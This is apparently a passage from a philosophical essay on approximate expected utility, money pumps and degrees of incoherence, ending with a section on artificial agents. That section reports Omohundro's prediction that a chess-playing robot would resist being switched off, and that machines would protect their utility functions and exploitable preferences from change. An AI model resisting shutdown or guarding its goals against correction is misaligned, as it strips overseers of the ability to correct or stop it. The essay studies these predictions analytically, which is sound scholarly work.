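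### What an agent loses by using the nearby utility

An affine utility is easier to use than most alternatives, because an agent can value each prize once and then take averages. Suppose an agent's own utility u never differs from ℓ by more than δ. Let A be the option on a menu with the highest ℓ, and B the option with the highest u. Then

u(A) ≥ ℓ(A) − δ ≥ ℓ(B) − δ ≥ u(B) − 2δ.

An agent who chooses by ℓ therefore loses at most 2δ, measured by the agent's own utility. If the ℓ-values of two options differ by more than 2δ, the agent ranks the options in the same order as ℓ does.

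With three prizes and 0.02-reduction, the loss is below 0.08, or an eight-percentage-point chance of the best prize. With eleven prizes, the bound from Theorem 1 rises to 0.40, which would allow ℓ to pick a ticket worth 0.3 over one worth 0.6. The better constants lower this bound to 0.15.

Chambers and Echenique see this as a link between two ways of describing imperfect behaviour. Some economists measure how badly people violate an axiom, while others assume that people maximise a standard utility but settle for an option close to the best. The theorems show that a small violation of the axiom implies this near-maximising behaviour. The error index of Echenique, Imai and Saito, which they also describe in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021), starts instead with a finite set of choices and doesn't assume that the person satisfies a relaxed axiom in choices outside that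 set.

### The repair from 25 to 27 per cent

The paper's main example is the clash between the common-ratio choices. For the agent modelled with prospect theory, the clash disappears if the 25 per cent chance of $3,000 is raised to 27 per cent, although raising it to about 25.3 per cent is enough.

The repair does not show that this agent satisfies either relaxed axiom with ε at 0.02. It covers only four lotteries, whereas the axioms and theorems cover all of them. It also starts from a strict preference, while ε-independence starts from an indifference. In the model, the agent is indifferent between a sure $3,000 and a 93.7 per cent chance of $4,000. A quarter of that chance is 23.4 per cent, which the agent finds as good as a 29.6 per cent chance of $3,000. The mixing probability therefore has to move from 0.25 to 0.296, more than twice the adjustment in the paper's example.

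The agent also needs a larger ε to satisfy ε-reduction. If $4,000 is the best prize, $3,000 has a utility of 0.937, so the affine utility of a 70 per cent chance of $3,000 is about 0.656. But the agent finds that lottery only as good as a 58 per cent chance of $4,000. The gap is about 0.074, and since the lottery has only two possible prizes, ε must be larger than that. The agent cannot satisfy ε-independence for any ε, because in the model a mixture of a sure $3,000 and the chance of $4,000 that the agent finds equally good is worse than either.

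The model's distance of up to 0.1 from expected utility comes from a graph in the paper that compares each chance of the best prize with the weight the model gives it. The proofs of the theorems use a different scale, on which a 0.8 chance of the best prize has a utility of 0.8 by definition, for every agent, so the gap is zero for every lottery in the graph. On that scale, a departure from expected utility shows up only in lotteries that include a middle prize, such as $3,000. The figure of 0.1 fairly describes how the model distorts probabilities, but one can't compare it with the theorems' bounds.

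The theorem's scale also depends on the best prize in the set. Suppose we add a prize of $4 million. The modelled agent would find a sure $4,000 about as good as a 0.7 per cent chance of $4 million, so every lottery over the smaller prizes now has a utility below 0.007. The agent's preferences among those lotteries haven't changed, but they now contribute almost nothing to the gap. A guarantee that choosing by ℓ loses less than 0.08 in utility would then be uninformative about a choice between $3,000 and a chance of $4,000. To get a useful guarantee for small decisions, we have to leave out the large prizes.

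Chambers and Echenique want their results to support the view, which they attribute to McGranaghan and colleagues, that small disturbances to expected utility can account for many common-ratio choices. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) objects to the usual way of modelling such disturbances, which adds a random amount to the value of each lottery. If the random amounts are small, the resulting utility stays close to an expected utility, but it is still almost certain to violate expected utility on every occasion. The paper discusses an alternative by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which the agent's utility function is always an expected utility but the values it assigns to the prizes vary at random.

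### When nobody knows the probabilities

Chambers and Echenique prove a separate theorem for bets on events whose probabilities are unknown. A bet x pays a sum of money in each possible event, and u(x) is the certain sum that the agent finds exactly as good. In the model, each extra dollar is worth the same, so an expected utility maximiser values a bet at its average payout, weighted by their own probabilities. Under the relaxed version of independence, the value of half of x plus half of y can differ from the average of u(x) and u(y) by up to φ(x, y), a bound that can depend on the bets.

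Theorem 3 assumes that for all bets x and y the sum

φ(x, y) + φ(2x, 2y)/2 + φ(4x, 4y)/4 + …

is no greater than some fixed number Θ. It concludes that some expected utility maximiser values every bet within Θ of what the agent does. To find that maximiser's value for a bet, the proof doubles the stakes again and again, asks what the agent would pay for the enlarged bet, and divides by the same factor. If the errors grow more slowly than the stakes, the division makes them vanish. For example, if an agent's error is never more than one cent at any stakes, the sum is at most two cents.

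The cautious agent whose bets on tomorrow's weather violated independence by $10 fails this condition. The agent judges bets by the least favourable odds, a rule called maxmin expected utility, so the error doubles whenever the stakes do. The sum in the theorem is therefore $10 + $10 + $10 and so on without end.

Maxmin agents rank bets the same way when all the stakes double. By Theorem 3, any agent with this property satisfies expected utility exactly if the condition holds. A gap of $1 at one level of stakes would be a gap of $1,000 at a thousand times those stakes. Any nonzero gap would therefore exceed a fixed limit at high enough stakes, so the gap must be zero.

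This result depends on letting the stakes rise without limit. If the chance of rain could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the maxmin agent values a bet at its average under even odds, less a tenth of the difference between its two payouts. If no bet pays more than $100, the agent's valuation is never more than $10 from that of someone who treats rain as an even chance. If the range were only 49 to 51 per cent, the largest gap would be $1. A maxmin agent can therefore be very close to expected utility relative to the stakes, although Theorem 3 cannot capture this.

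Smooth ambiguity preferences, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji introduced in 2005, can pass the test. An agent with these preferences considers several possible sets of odds and judges how likely each set is. They work out the average payout under each set, apply a function f to each average, and then average the results, weighted by how likely each set is. If f is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility, and if f curves downwards, the agent dislikes unknown odds. Chambers and Echenique show that when f(z) = z − e^(−z), the resulting utility is always within 1 of an expected utility that uses the average of the possible odds. They prove the same for f(z) = √(1 + z²), which describes an agent who likes unknown odds. Both functions become almost straight as z grows, so the agent's like or dislike of unknown odds fades as the stakes rise.

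The first of these agents can still have the usual preferences about Ellsberg's urn. Suppose amounts are in dollars and the agent thinks every number of black balls from 0 to 60 is equally likely. The agent values the $100 bet on red at $33.33 and the bet on black at about $33.31, so it prefers the known odds, but would pay only about two cents for them. A maxmin agent who takes every mixture of balls seriously values the bet on black at $0. Both agents choose red over black, so we can't tell from that choice alone whether an agent's preferences are close to expected utility.

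### What closeness leaves open

Preferences with a small ε can still have a fault that many people would consider serious. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) gives an example from a parallel theorem about groups. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if everyone maximises expected utility, and a decision-maker respects the group's unanimous preferences, then the decision-maker's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Nascimento lets the decision-maker go against unanimous preferences by up to ε, and proves that the decision-maker's utility is still within ε/2 of a weighted sum, however many members the group has.

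Suppose a group has two members, and the decision-maker cares only about the first. A strict version of Harsanyi's condition requires the decision-maker to prefer an option that is better for the second member and no worse for the first. This decision-maker violates it by being indifferent when the options are equally good for the first member. The relaxed version requires only that the decision-maker not rank the better option lower by ε or more, which this decision-maker satisfies for every ε above zero. There is always a nearby utility function that gives the second member a tiny positive weight. But if fairness requires giving everyone some weight, a decision-maker who gives one person none has not nearly met that requirement.

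Similarly, the mother with one treat may very slightly prefer to toss the coin. She could satisfy ε-reduction with a tiny ε, and an affine utility would come close to describing her choices. But that utility would make the toss no better than giving the treat to either child, so it would leave out the fairness she cares about. The theorem does not show that this utility is a corrected version of hers.

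The 2δ result is also neutral. An agent who chooses by ℓ loses at most 2δ according to u, and the same holds with u and ℓ swapped. To decide which loss is real, we need to know why the two utilities differ. Chambers and Echenique cite a 2024 study by Ryan Oprea, who traced many violations of expected utility to the difficulty of evaluating complex options. If an agent departs from ℓ only because the calculation is hard, ℓ is probably a better guide to what they want, but u is probably better if they depart from ℓ because they value certainty or fairness.

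An agent who wants to satisfy independence still has to choose among several affine utilities. The theorem's ℓ gives $3,000 the value it has when it is certain, which is 0.937 for the modelled agent. With that value, the agent should keep the sure $3,000 but switch from the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to the 25 per cent chance of $3,000. We could instead work out the value of $3,000 from the smaller chances. The agent finds a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 as good as a 19.8 per cent chance of $4,000, which gives a utility of about 0.79. With that value, the agent should keep the 20 per cent chance of $4,000 but give up the sure $3,000 for the 80 per cent chance of $4,000.

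The first correction lowers the agent's own utility by about 0.002 and the second by about 0.137, which seems to favour the first. But that utility includes the extra value the agent gives to certainty. Someone who thinks certainty led the agent into error would not use that utility to measure the loss.

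## What a small violation costs and whether closer is better

An agent whose utility is close to an affine one may still violate independence, and a dealer may exploit the agent, but the closeness limits how much the dealer can take. In the Independence Money Pump, Dana holds BpC but expects to end up with ApC unless she pays, so she will pay any fee that leaves her better off than ApC would. If u is her own utility, she can lose up to the difference between u(BpC) and u(ApC).

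### A ceiling on the loss

The limit that follows is a new derivation, not a result from the works discussed so far. Suppose u never differs from some affine utility ℓ by more than δ. Replacing u with ℓ changes each of the two values by at most δ, so

u(BpC) − u(ApC) ≤ ℓ(BpC) − ℓ(ApC) + 2δ.

Because ℓ is linear in the probabilities, the shared part C cancels, and the right-hand side equals

p[ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)] + 2δ.

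Dana prefers A to B, so even if ℓ ranks B above A, the gap must be smaller than 2δ. One pump therefore costs her less than

2δp + 2δ = 2δ(1 + p).

Let δ be 0.04, the bound that Chambers and Echenique's first theorem gives for three prizes when ε is 0.02, and let p be two thirds, as in Dana's case. The ceiling is then about 0.13 of the distance from the worst prize to the best. If the prizes run from nothing to $3 million, a loss that large is as bad as a drop of 13 percentage points in the chance of winning $3 million, which is worth about $400,000 on average. A violation that looks small in probability terms may therefore allow a large fee. The ceiling drops to about 0.11 if A is a sure prize, because the theorem's ℓ agrees with u on sure prizes and so ranks B above A by less than δ, if at all.

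Actual losses can be well below the ceiling. Suppose again that Dana values a lottery at its average payout in millions, plus 0.6 if there is no chance of getting nothing. The average payout plus 0.3 is always within 0.3 of her utility, so the ceiling is $1 million. But she values BpC at 1.00 and ApC at 0.67, so she would pay at most about $333,000. In the example with $50 and $100.01, the ceiling for the agent who adds one cent to the value of anything certain is 1.5 cents, but the agent would pay at most a quarter of a cent.

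### Many small losses

The factor 1 + p is the expected number of choices Dana makes if she refuses to pay and keeps B, since she makes the first choice for certain and the second with probability p. The derivation extends to longer trees. If an agent works backwards and considers only what it can still reach, its loss compared with any available plan is at most 2δ times the expected number of choices on that plan.

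At each later choice, the agent picks the option with the highest u and so loses at most 2δ as measured by ℓ. Because ℓ is an average, each loss counts toward the total in proportion to the chance of reaching that choice. The agent makes the first choice by u itself, which adds no loss, but converting the total from ℓ back to u can add another 2δ. The total loss is therefore at most 2δ times the expected number of choices, including the first. When δ is 0.04, this limit reaches the whole distance from the worst prize to the best at 12.5 expected choices, so a small δ does not guarantee a small loss over a long series of carefully arranged choices.

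Such a series may be hard to arrange, because the dealer needs a new lottery each time, and *Money pumping* notes that the opportunity may never recur. The agent with the one-cent bonus loses a quarter of a cent each time, so it would have to meet 40,000 dealers to lose $100.

Agents with cyclic preferences are in a worse position. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson describes a ruinous pump in which such an agent pays more than $1 million at the first offer. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and keeps these preferences when every option comes with an extra penny. A dealer can therefore lead the agent around the cycle repeatedly, leaving it a penny worse off each lap. If the dealer puts all the laps into one decision tree, an agent who reasons backwards from the end pays the whole sum at the start.

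This pump doesn't work on Dana, because her preferences are transitive. An agent who looks ahead and has transitive preferences takes the best option in a tree without chance events, however many offers the dealer adds. To take a large sum from someone who violates independence only slightly, the dealer has to put chance events between the choices, and each extra choice raises the limit by at most 2δ.

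The mother keeps paying a penny for another toss, and so looks like an exception, only if she considers one offer at a time. If she looks ahead to a fixed number of tosses, she will see that only the last one matters and will pay once.

Gustafsson doesn't think the size of the loss matters. A critic objected in 1974 that people with cyclic preferences need only suffer negligible losses. Gustafsson replies, following the philosopher Frederic Schick, that paying anything for something one could have kept for free is enough to show irrationality. This doesn't settle whether someone who can lose a cent is less irrational than someone who can lose a fortune. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this kind of question mainly for beliefs.

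### Degrees of incoherence in belief

Suppose Ravi is 60 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60 per cent confident that it won't. His degrees of belief, or credences, are incoherent, meaning that they break the laws of probability. He regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it stays dry. If he buys both, he pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. Dutch books play the same role in arguments about belief as money pumps do in arguments about preference.

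Almost nobody has perfectly coherent credences about everything. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argued that coherence is an ideal rather than an absolute requirement, and that an ideal nobody can reach may still matter if we can make sense of coming closer to it. He compared coherence to the specification for a cylindrical machine part. No machinist can make a perfect cylinder, but a part closer to the specification is better.

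Zynda showed how to put incoherent beliefs in order, from less to more coherent. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, assign them numbers. They find the bets that guarantee the largest loss relative to the size of the bets, since otherwise anyone could double Ravi's incoherence by doubling the stakes. But the size of a bet can mean the stake, the most Ravi could lose on it or the most the other side could lose. One can then add up the sizes of the bets or use only the largest. Ravi's guaranteed loss of 20 cents gives six different results:

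| Size of each bet | Dividing by the sum | Dividing by the largest |
|---|---|---|
| The stake ($1) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The most Ravi could lose (60 cents) | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| The most the other side could lose (40 cents) | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The choice of measure can also change who counts as more incoherent. Suppose Ravi's neighbour would pay $1.01 for a guaranteed dollar. Dividing the neighbour's sure loss by the stake gives a rate of 0.01, far below Ravi's. Dividing it by the most the neighbour could lose gives a rate of 1, far above Ravi's, because both amounts are one cent. The rate would still be 1 if the neighbour paid $5 for the dollar. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, argues that one of the Dutch book measures, and a corresponding measure of distance, are better than the rest for judging a whole set of beliefs.

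Schervish and colleagues also apply their method to choices. A statistician who always tests a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting it if it is true, however precise the data are. With precise data, preferring this test to a 10 per cent test makes sense only for someone at least 72.2 per cent confident in the hypothesis. With data half as precise, preferring it to a 1 per cent test makes sense only for someone at most 69.8 per cent confident. A gambler can combine the two preferences to guarantee that the statistician loses about 2.4 per cent of the amount at risk, or about 8 per cent with the best choice of tests.

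The statistician never stated a belief, so this is a step towards measuring incoherence in preferences. But the method works by finding a conflict between the probabilities that the choices imply, so it can't be applied in this form to Dana, who knows all the odds and still violates independence.

### Two benefits of moving closer

A measure of incoherence is of little use unless a lower value is better in some way. De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, show that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's beliefs more accurate. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Ravi's score is 0.52 whether or not it rains. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he moves halfway, to 0.55 and 0.55, his score improves to 0.505, and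 his guaranteed loss on the two bets falls from 20 cents to 10. If he moves all the way, his score is 0.50 and he has no guaranteed loss.

De Bona and Staffel later proved that approximating coherence in a certain way delivers both benefits together. Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) uses such results to explain why being less irrational is better even for people who will never be perfectly rational.

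Lotteries also offer a similar benefit of reduced exploitability. Suppose an agent replaces u with a blend that gives ℓ weight λ and u the rest. The blend is never more than (1 − λ)δ from ℓ, so the maximum loss from a single pump is 2(1 − λ)δ(1 + p), which falls steadily to zero as λ rises to 1. The loss from a particular pump may increase over part of that range, but it can't exceed this maximum.

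The gain in accuracy has no counterpart for preferences. We can check Ravi's credences against tomorrow's weather, but no event will settle whether Dana was right to care about certainty. If she has miscalculated what she wants, her preferences can be wrong by her own standards, and ℓ may fit those standards better. If she hasn't, moving towards ℓ makes her harder to exploit but takes her preferences further from what she cares about.

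### Which way to move

Even for beliefs, the guarantee covers only some ways of becoming more coherent. Suppose Ravi's sister is 90 per cent confident of rain and 20 per cent confident that it will stay dry. Her credences add up to 1.1 and his to 1.2, so she is closer to coherence. If it stays dry, though, her Brier score is 1.45, worse than his 0.52. In a 2024 paper in *Synthese*, Molinari asked whether being less incoherent is still better in cases like this. He found that De Bona and Staffel's numbers measure exactly the largest improvement in accuracy that a person could have had whatever happened. Ravi misses a guaranteed improvement of 0.02, and his sister misses only 0.005.

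So less incoherent beliefs are better in general if and only if it is better to miss less guaranteed accuracy. Molinari sees some intuitive support for the claim that missing less is better, but no conclusive argument. Similarly, for preferences, a low limit on what a dealer can take from an agent shows that the agent can't lose much that they could have kept for certain, but not that they generally choose well.

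Konek makes this point about action in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. In his example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20 per cent chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent credences are again 0.5 and 0.5. Adopting them would protect him from Dutch books but make his credence in heads inaccurate.

Suppose Joshua must choose between an option worth 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another worth −1 on heads and 6 on tails. The real chances are 0.2 for heads and 0.8 for tails, so the options are worth 3.8 and 4.6 on average. Joshua's credence in heads is 0.2, but his credence in tails is below 0.8, so he could make his credences coherent by raising either one until they add up to 1. If he chooses using his credence in heads, he takes the better option now, but he will switch to the worse one once that credence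 rises above a third. He should therefore leave his credence in heads alone and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. Going halfway to either coherent pair reduces his exploitability by the same amount, so a measure of exploitability doesn't show which credence he should raise.

Konek concludes that a Dutch book reveals a fault but that its size doesn't measure how well someone's beliefs guide their actions. He proposes measuring this guidance directly, by how far a person's choices fall short of the best available ones on average over many possible decisions. For beliefs about a proposition and its negation, he proves that some move towards coherence improves both accuracy and guidance if the two are measured in similar enough ways. Some standard pairs of measures aren't similar enough, and then no single move is certain to improve both.

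This objection is even stronger for preferences. Suppose someone finds a sure bicycle as good as a 0.7 chance of the holiday, but values a raffle ticket for the bicycle as if the bicycle were only as good as a 0.5 chance of the holiday. A compromise at 0.6 would reduce the inconsistency. But if the person would settle on 0.5 after careful thought, the compromise improves their choices about sure bicycles and worsens their choices about raffle tickets. Joshua could look up the chances to find out which of his credences was wrong, but this person can only reflect, and reflection may not settle which valuation is wrong.

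### Luck, effort and other faults

Another objection is that luck can decide who is less incoherent. Babic, in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, describes two people who are unsure how biased a coin is. Each spreads their confidence over the possible biases, in amounts that should total 1. The first person's total is infinite and the second's is about 3.14, so the second is less incoherent. They toss the coin once and update by the usual rule, but without rescaling the total to 1. The second person's total becomes about 1.57 however the coin lands. The first person's total stays infinite if it lands tails but becomes exactly 1 if it lands heads, in which case the first person is now less incoherent. Both people reasoned in the same way, and Babic thinks that a judgement about their rationality should not depend on the toss.

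Rescaling after each update would avoid the reversal, but it would also remove all of the second person's incoherence, and therefore the difference of degree that the measure was supposed to capture.

The objection is much weaker for preferences over lotteries with known chances. Ravi's beliefs should change when he learns something, but Dana's ranking of all lotteries can stay the same after the die has landed. Keeping utilities between 0 and 1 also rules out infinite distances. Luck can still affect which preferences a person will need. For example, someone who violates independence only when the holiday is among the prizes will have no further trouble once the holiday has gone to someone else. But we can still judge their whole ranking, including the part they no longer need.

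Effort is a more serious problem. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that people with limited time and attention must often choose between methods that lead to good decisions and methods that keep their decisions coherent. His example is a car buyer who picks the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case the buyer picks the one with the higher safety rating. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C because they are safer, but prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. Always buying the cheapest car would avoid this cycle, but the buyer would then ignore safety unless the prices were equal.

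Thorstad's car buyer violates transitivity, but a similar example can be given for independence. Suppose a gambler follows a quick rule: take the likelier prize, unless the chances are within five percentage points of each other, and then take the bigger one. In the first common-ratio choice, the chances differ by 20 points, so the gambler takes the sure $3,000. In the second, they differ by only five, so the gambler takes the 20 per cent chance of $4,000. A stricter gambler could always take the likelier prize and compare sizes only when the chances are equal. That rule satisfies independence, though not continuity, but a gambler who followed it would prefer a 25 per cent chance of $1 to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000.

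Calculating the average payout each time would be better than either rule, but it takes more effort. This trade-off is between methods of deciding, so it doesn't conflict with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which compares one set of credences with another. But it means the effort of becoming more coherent may be better used elsewhere, and that applies to satisfying independence as much as to obeying the laws of probability.

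The most general objection comes from economics. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome fails, it may be better for other conditions to fail too. For example, breaking up a monopoly may do harm if the industry pollutes, because competing firms would produce more. In discussing how incoherent people should update, Babic observes that this problem of the second best goes against the idea of approximate coherence, on which someone who falls short of the ideal should still try to be close to it.

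Suppose sellers of gambles exaggerate, so that the real chance of winning is seven eighths of any advertised chance below certainty. A customer believes the advertisements but is biased towards certainty. In the common-ratio choices, the customer takes a sure $3,000 over an advertised 80 per cent chance of $4,000, then takes an advertised 20 per cent chance of $4,000 over an advertised 25 per cent chance of $3,000. These choices violate independence at the advertised odds, but at the real odds each has the higher average payout: $3,000 against $2,800, and $700 against about $656.

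If the customer overcame the bias and went by average payout but still trusted the advertisements, they would satisfy independence but give up the sure $3,000 for a gamble worth $2,800. This objection applies unchanged to preferences, because it requires only two faults that offset each other. It doesn't show that violating independence usually helps. The customer would do best to correct both faults, and someone whose other faults have nothing to do with certainty can't defend violating independence this way.

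### Four views of near-satisfaction

There are at least four views of an agent whose utility stays within a small δ of an affine one. They give different verdicts on the agent with the one-cent bonus and on Dana, whose bonus is $600,000:

| View | One-cent bonus | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Small violations are fully rational | Rational | Irrational |
| Smaller violations are less irrational | Slightly irrational | More irrational |
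| Closeness only justifies a simpler model | The model fits well | The model fits badly |
| Closeness has no weight, because independence is not a norm | No fault | No fault |

The best argument for tolerating small violations is that nobody should spend an hour removing one that can cost them a quarter of a cent. That is sensible, but Gustafsson's argument is about whether the preferences are rational, and preferences can be irrational even when they aren't worth fixing.

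It is also hard to say how large the tolerance should be. If it is a fixed δ, adding a $4 million prize to the scale can bring the same preferences about $3,000 and $4,000 within the tolerance. If it is a sum of money, it has to depend on how rich the agent is and how many choices they will face, since the limit on the loss grows with each choice. Such a tolerance could be useful to an adviser who knows the client's circumstances, but it would be a poor general standard of rationality.

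The view that smaller violations are less irrational doesn't require a cutoff. It suits people who accept independence and regard their own violations as errors. They can reduce the most that a dealer could take from them by moving towards a nearby affine utility, and their reason for doing so is similar to that of Zynda's machinist. But the view doesn't let us rank every pair of agents by their distance from expected utility, because different measures may rank them differently, as they do with Ravi and his neighbour. An agent's other faults may also make the closer preferences worse in practice.

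Chambers and Echenique's theorems directly support only the modelling view. Choosing by ℓ loses at most 2δ, whether the agent departs from ℓ through carelessness or on principle. An economist can rely on this bound without deciding whether the agent is rational, so the modelling view is compatible with each of the others. It is also the least ambitious view, because a good fit gives the agent no reason to change anything.

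Buchak's principled violator is the best example for people who give closeness no weight, because the same defence applies to small and large violations. Field makes a parallel case about beliefs in *Embracing Incoherence*, arguing that incoherence is sometimes permissible and that rationality sometimes requires a conflict between what a person believes and what they believe they ought to believe. If Field is right, becoming more coherent does not always make a person more rational.

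This last view has to answer the sequential arguments in full by explaining why it is not a fault to pay Gustafsson's dealer or to keep a gamble one no longer prefers. It also goes too far if it treats closeness as irrelevant for everyone. The participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment who changed their choices to fit independence had a reason to come closer, whether or not the axiom binds everyone else. An agent who deliberately values certainty has no such reason, and a small δ shows only that this agent values it slightly.

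## Independence in artificial agents

A person who values certainty slightly can go on doing so and lose almost nothing. Some writers on artificial intelligence think that a capable enough machine would drop this preference, because it would find and remove any preference that others could exploit. If they are right, advanced machines will satisfy independence whether or not rationality requires it. The axiom also matters to designers because the standard way of planning a series of actions finds the best plan only for agents that satisfy it.

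### Exploitation as a prediction

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would represent their goals as utility functions and try to make their actions "approximate rational economic behavior". He explained why in a talk that March, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Market competitors and rival species, he argued, profit from each other's irrational behaviour, which tends to remove it, but they put pressure only on weaknesses they have already found. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible weakness and remove it, as long as this did not use too many resources.

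Omohundro's example agent violates transitivity. It prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019) adapts Allais's choices to show a violation of independence. A person prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. They pay a penny to switch gambles before a coin toss and, if the toss doesn't eliminate them, another penny to switch back, as the myopic Dana pays the dealer twice.

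An agent that looks ahead would escape this scheme, but not Gustafsson's pump. Yudkowsky draws a much broader conclusion from the example, that anyone whose choices do not fit expected utility theory is using a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy is better in some respect and worse in none.

Yudkowsky considers the reply that people value the feeling of certainty, and answers that a minute of that feeling is seldom worth giving up a likely $5 million. But a machine could value certainty without any such feeling if a designer programmed it to rank lotteries by Buchak's formula. Yudkowsky's answer would not apply to that machine.

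In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that no theorem supports the broad conclusion. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from the axioms and does not concern dominated strategies. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument is a theorem about dominated strategies by the statistician Abraham Wald. Thornley replies that Wald's theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences. In its standard form, the theorem also evaluates a strategy by its average loss in each possible situation, so it assumes the averaging over known chances that Dana rejects.

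Thornley points out that Omohundro's case for independence relied on Green's work on exploiting agents that violate it. Green assumed all the other axioms, and thought the result gave "only a qualified bolstering" to the argument for independence. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps assume completeness, so they cannot compel an agent that is unable to compare some options. This objection holds for the strong version of independence, but not for the pump against Dana.

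Thornley also proposes that agents with incomplete preferences never choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. This policy protects them from the money pumps for completeness without ever making them act against a preference. It would not protect Dana, because the sure million she takes after the roll is better than the lottery she turned down.

In the comments, a critic replies that one can state a theorem about dominated strategies if completeness is one of its assumptions. The two sides agree about the mathematics and disagree mainly about whether earlier writers misled their readers.

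Thornley's more important point is that Gustafsson and the writers on AI draw different conclusions from money pumps. Gustafsson concludes that agents who violate the axiom are irrational, so he can ignore how rarely they meet a dealer who would exploit them. That rarity matters to anyone predicting that machines will stop violating the axiom, because a weakness that nobody exploits does the machine no harm, and neither its developers nor the machine itself would gain much by removing it.

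### How close the prediction needs to be

Omohundro's wording allows for approximation. He treats the fully rational agent as a limit, and expects a machine to remove its irrationalities only when doing so takes few enough resources. The agent that adds one cent to the value of anything certain can lose at most a quarter of a cent to each dealer. If finding and correcting this fault costs a dollar in computing time, the correction is worthwhile only if the agent expects to meet at least 400 dealers.

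A developer may run many copies of the same system, though. If a million copies each meet one dealer a day, together they lose up to $2,500 a day, so the dollar is worth spending. The pressure on a machine to satisfy independence therefore depends on how much it loses each time and how often, not on how far its preferences are from expected utility in terms of probability.

An agent can also stop the losses without correcting its preferences. Suppose a program has Dana's preferences and can rewrite itself before the die roll. It ranks BpC above ApC, so it would like its later self to keep the gamble, and it can add a rule that makes it do so. It could instead satisfy independence by changing its preferences to rank ApC above BpC, but that would lead to a lottery it currently considers worse, so adding the rule is better by its present standards.

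Omohundro argues that machines will protect their utility functions because changing them would produce worse results by their current standards. The same reasoning suggests that an agent that violates independence would protect the preferences that violate it. Exploitation may therefore lead a machine to stick to its plans, as resolute and updateless agents do, without changing its preferences among lotteries. The argument supports the prediction that capable machines will be hard to exploit, but not the prediction that they will maximise expected utility.

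Omohundro's further predictions don't need exact independence. He expected that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games once it is off. If an agent's utility is within δ of an affine one, both utilities rank two options the same way whenever the options differ in utility by more than 2δ. For this robot, the difference between running and being off would normally be large. The prediction depends much more on what the robot values, which independence doesn't determine.

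### From preferences to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, the agent receives a numerical reward after each step and learns to maximize the average total. Researchers often assume that such rewards can express any goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask what conditions an agent's preferences must meet for such rewards to express them.

They describe the agent as moving through a set of states. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state, and a trajectory is a series of transitions. The outcomes in their lotteries are whole trajectories. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every trajectory then has a utility, but a designer would have to specify a separate number for each one, and the agent might have to consult its entire past before every choice.

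Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh therefore add an axiom they call memorylessness. If two lotteries start from the same state, putting the same earlier trajectory in front of both must not change which one the agent prefers. Let t be a transition, and let L be any lottery over what happens afterwards. By memorylessness, the agent ranks the lotteries L in the same order with t in front as without it. Both rankings satisfy expected utility theory, and the utilities in that theory are fixed except for the zero point and the unit. So there must be two numbers, r(t) and m(t), with m(t) above zero, such that

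u(t followed by L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L).

The first number is an ordinary reward, and the second multiplies the value of everything that comes later. For example, suppose a delivery robot scrapes its camera on a gate, which loses it one point and halves the value of its later deliveries. Two routes that would have been worth 10 and 6 from there are then worth 4 and 2, including the lost point. The better route is still better, so the robot can choose between them without remembering the gate.

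To get the usual sum of rewards, every multiplier has to be 1, and this requires a stronger axiom called additivity. Take an even chance of some trajectory T or of stopping at once. If we swap the two sides of the coin, the lottery stays the same. Additivity lets us put a transition t in front of whatever follows heads in both versions. An even chance of "t, then T" or stopping must then be exactly as good as an even chance of t alone or T alone. In utilities,

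r(t) + m(t)u(T) = r(t) + u(T),

so m(t) must be 1 unless u(T) is zero. Satisfying independence and ignoring the past are therefore not enough to guarantee that a simple sum of rewards can express an agent's goals.

Memorylessness stops an agent from caring about what has happened, whereas independence stops it from caring about what might have happened. A robot with one treat for two children could reason like Machina's mother and still satisfy independence, because a trajectory in which a child loses a fair toss differs from one in which the robot passes the child over. But the robot would have to remember the toss, or it would want to toss again. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state in cases like this.

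### Solving a problem backwards

Once a designer has chosen an objective, the agent needs a way to find the best plan. The standard method, dynamic programming, starts at the last step and finds the best action in every state the agent might be in. It then works back to the beginning one step at a time, finding the best action in each state given the later choices it has already settled. The method is efficient because it never compares whole plans.

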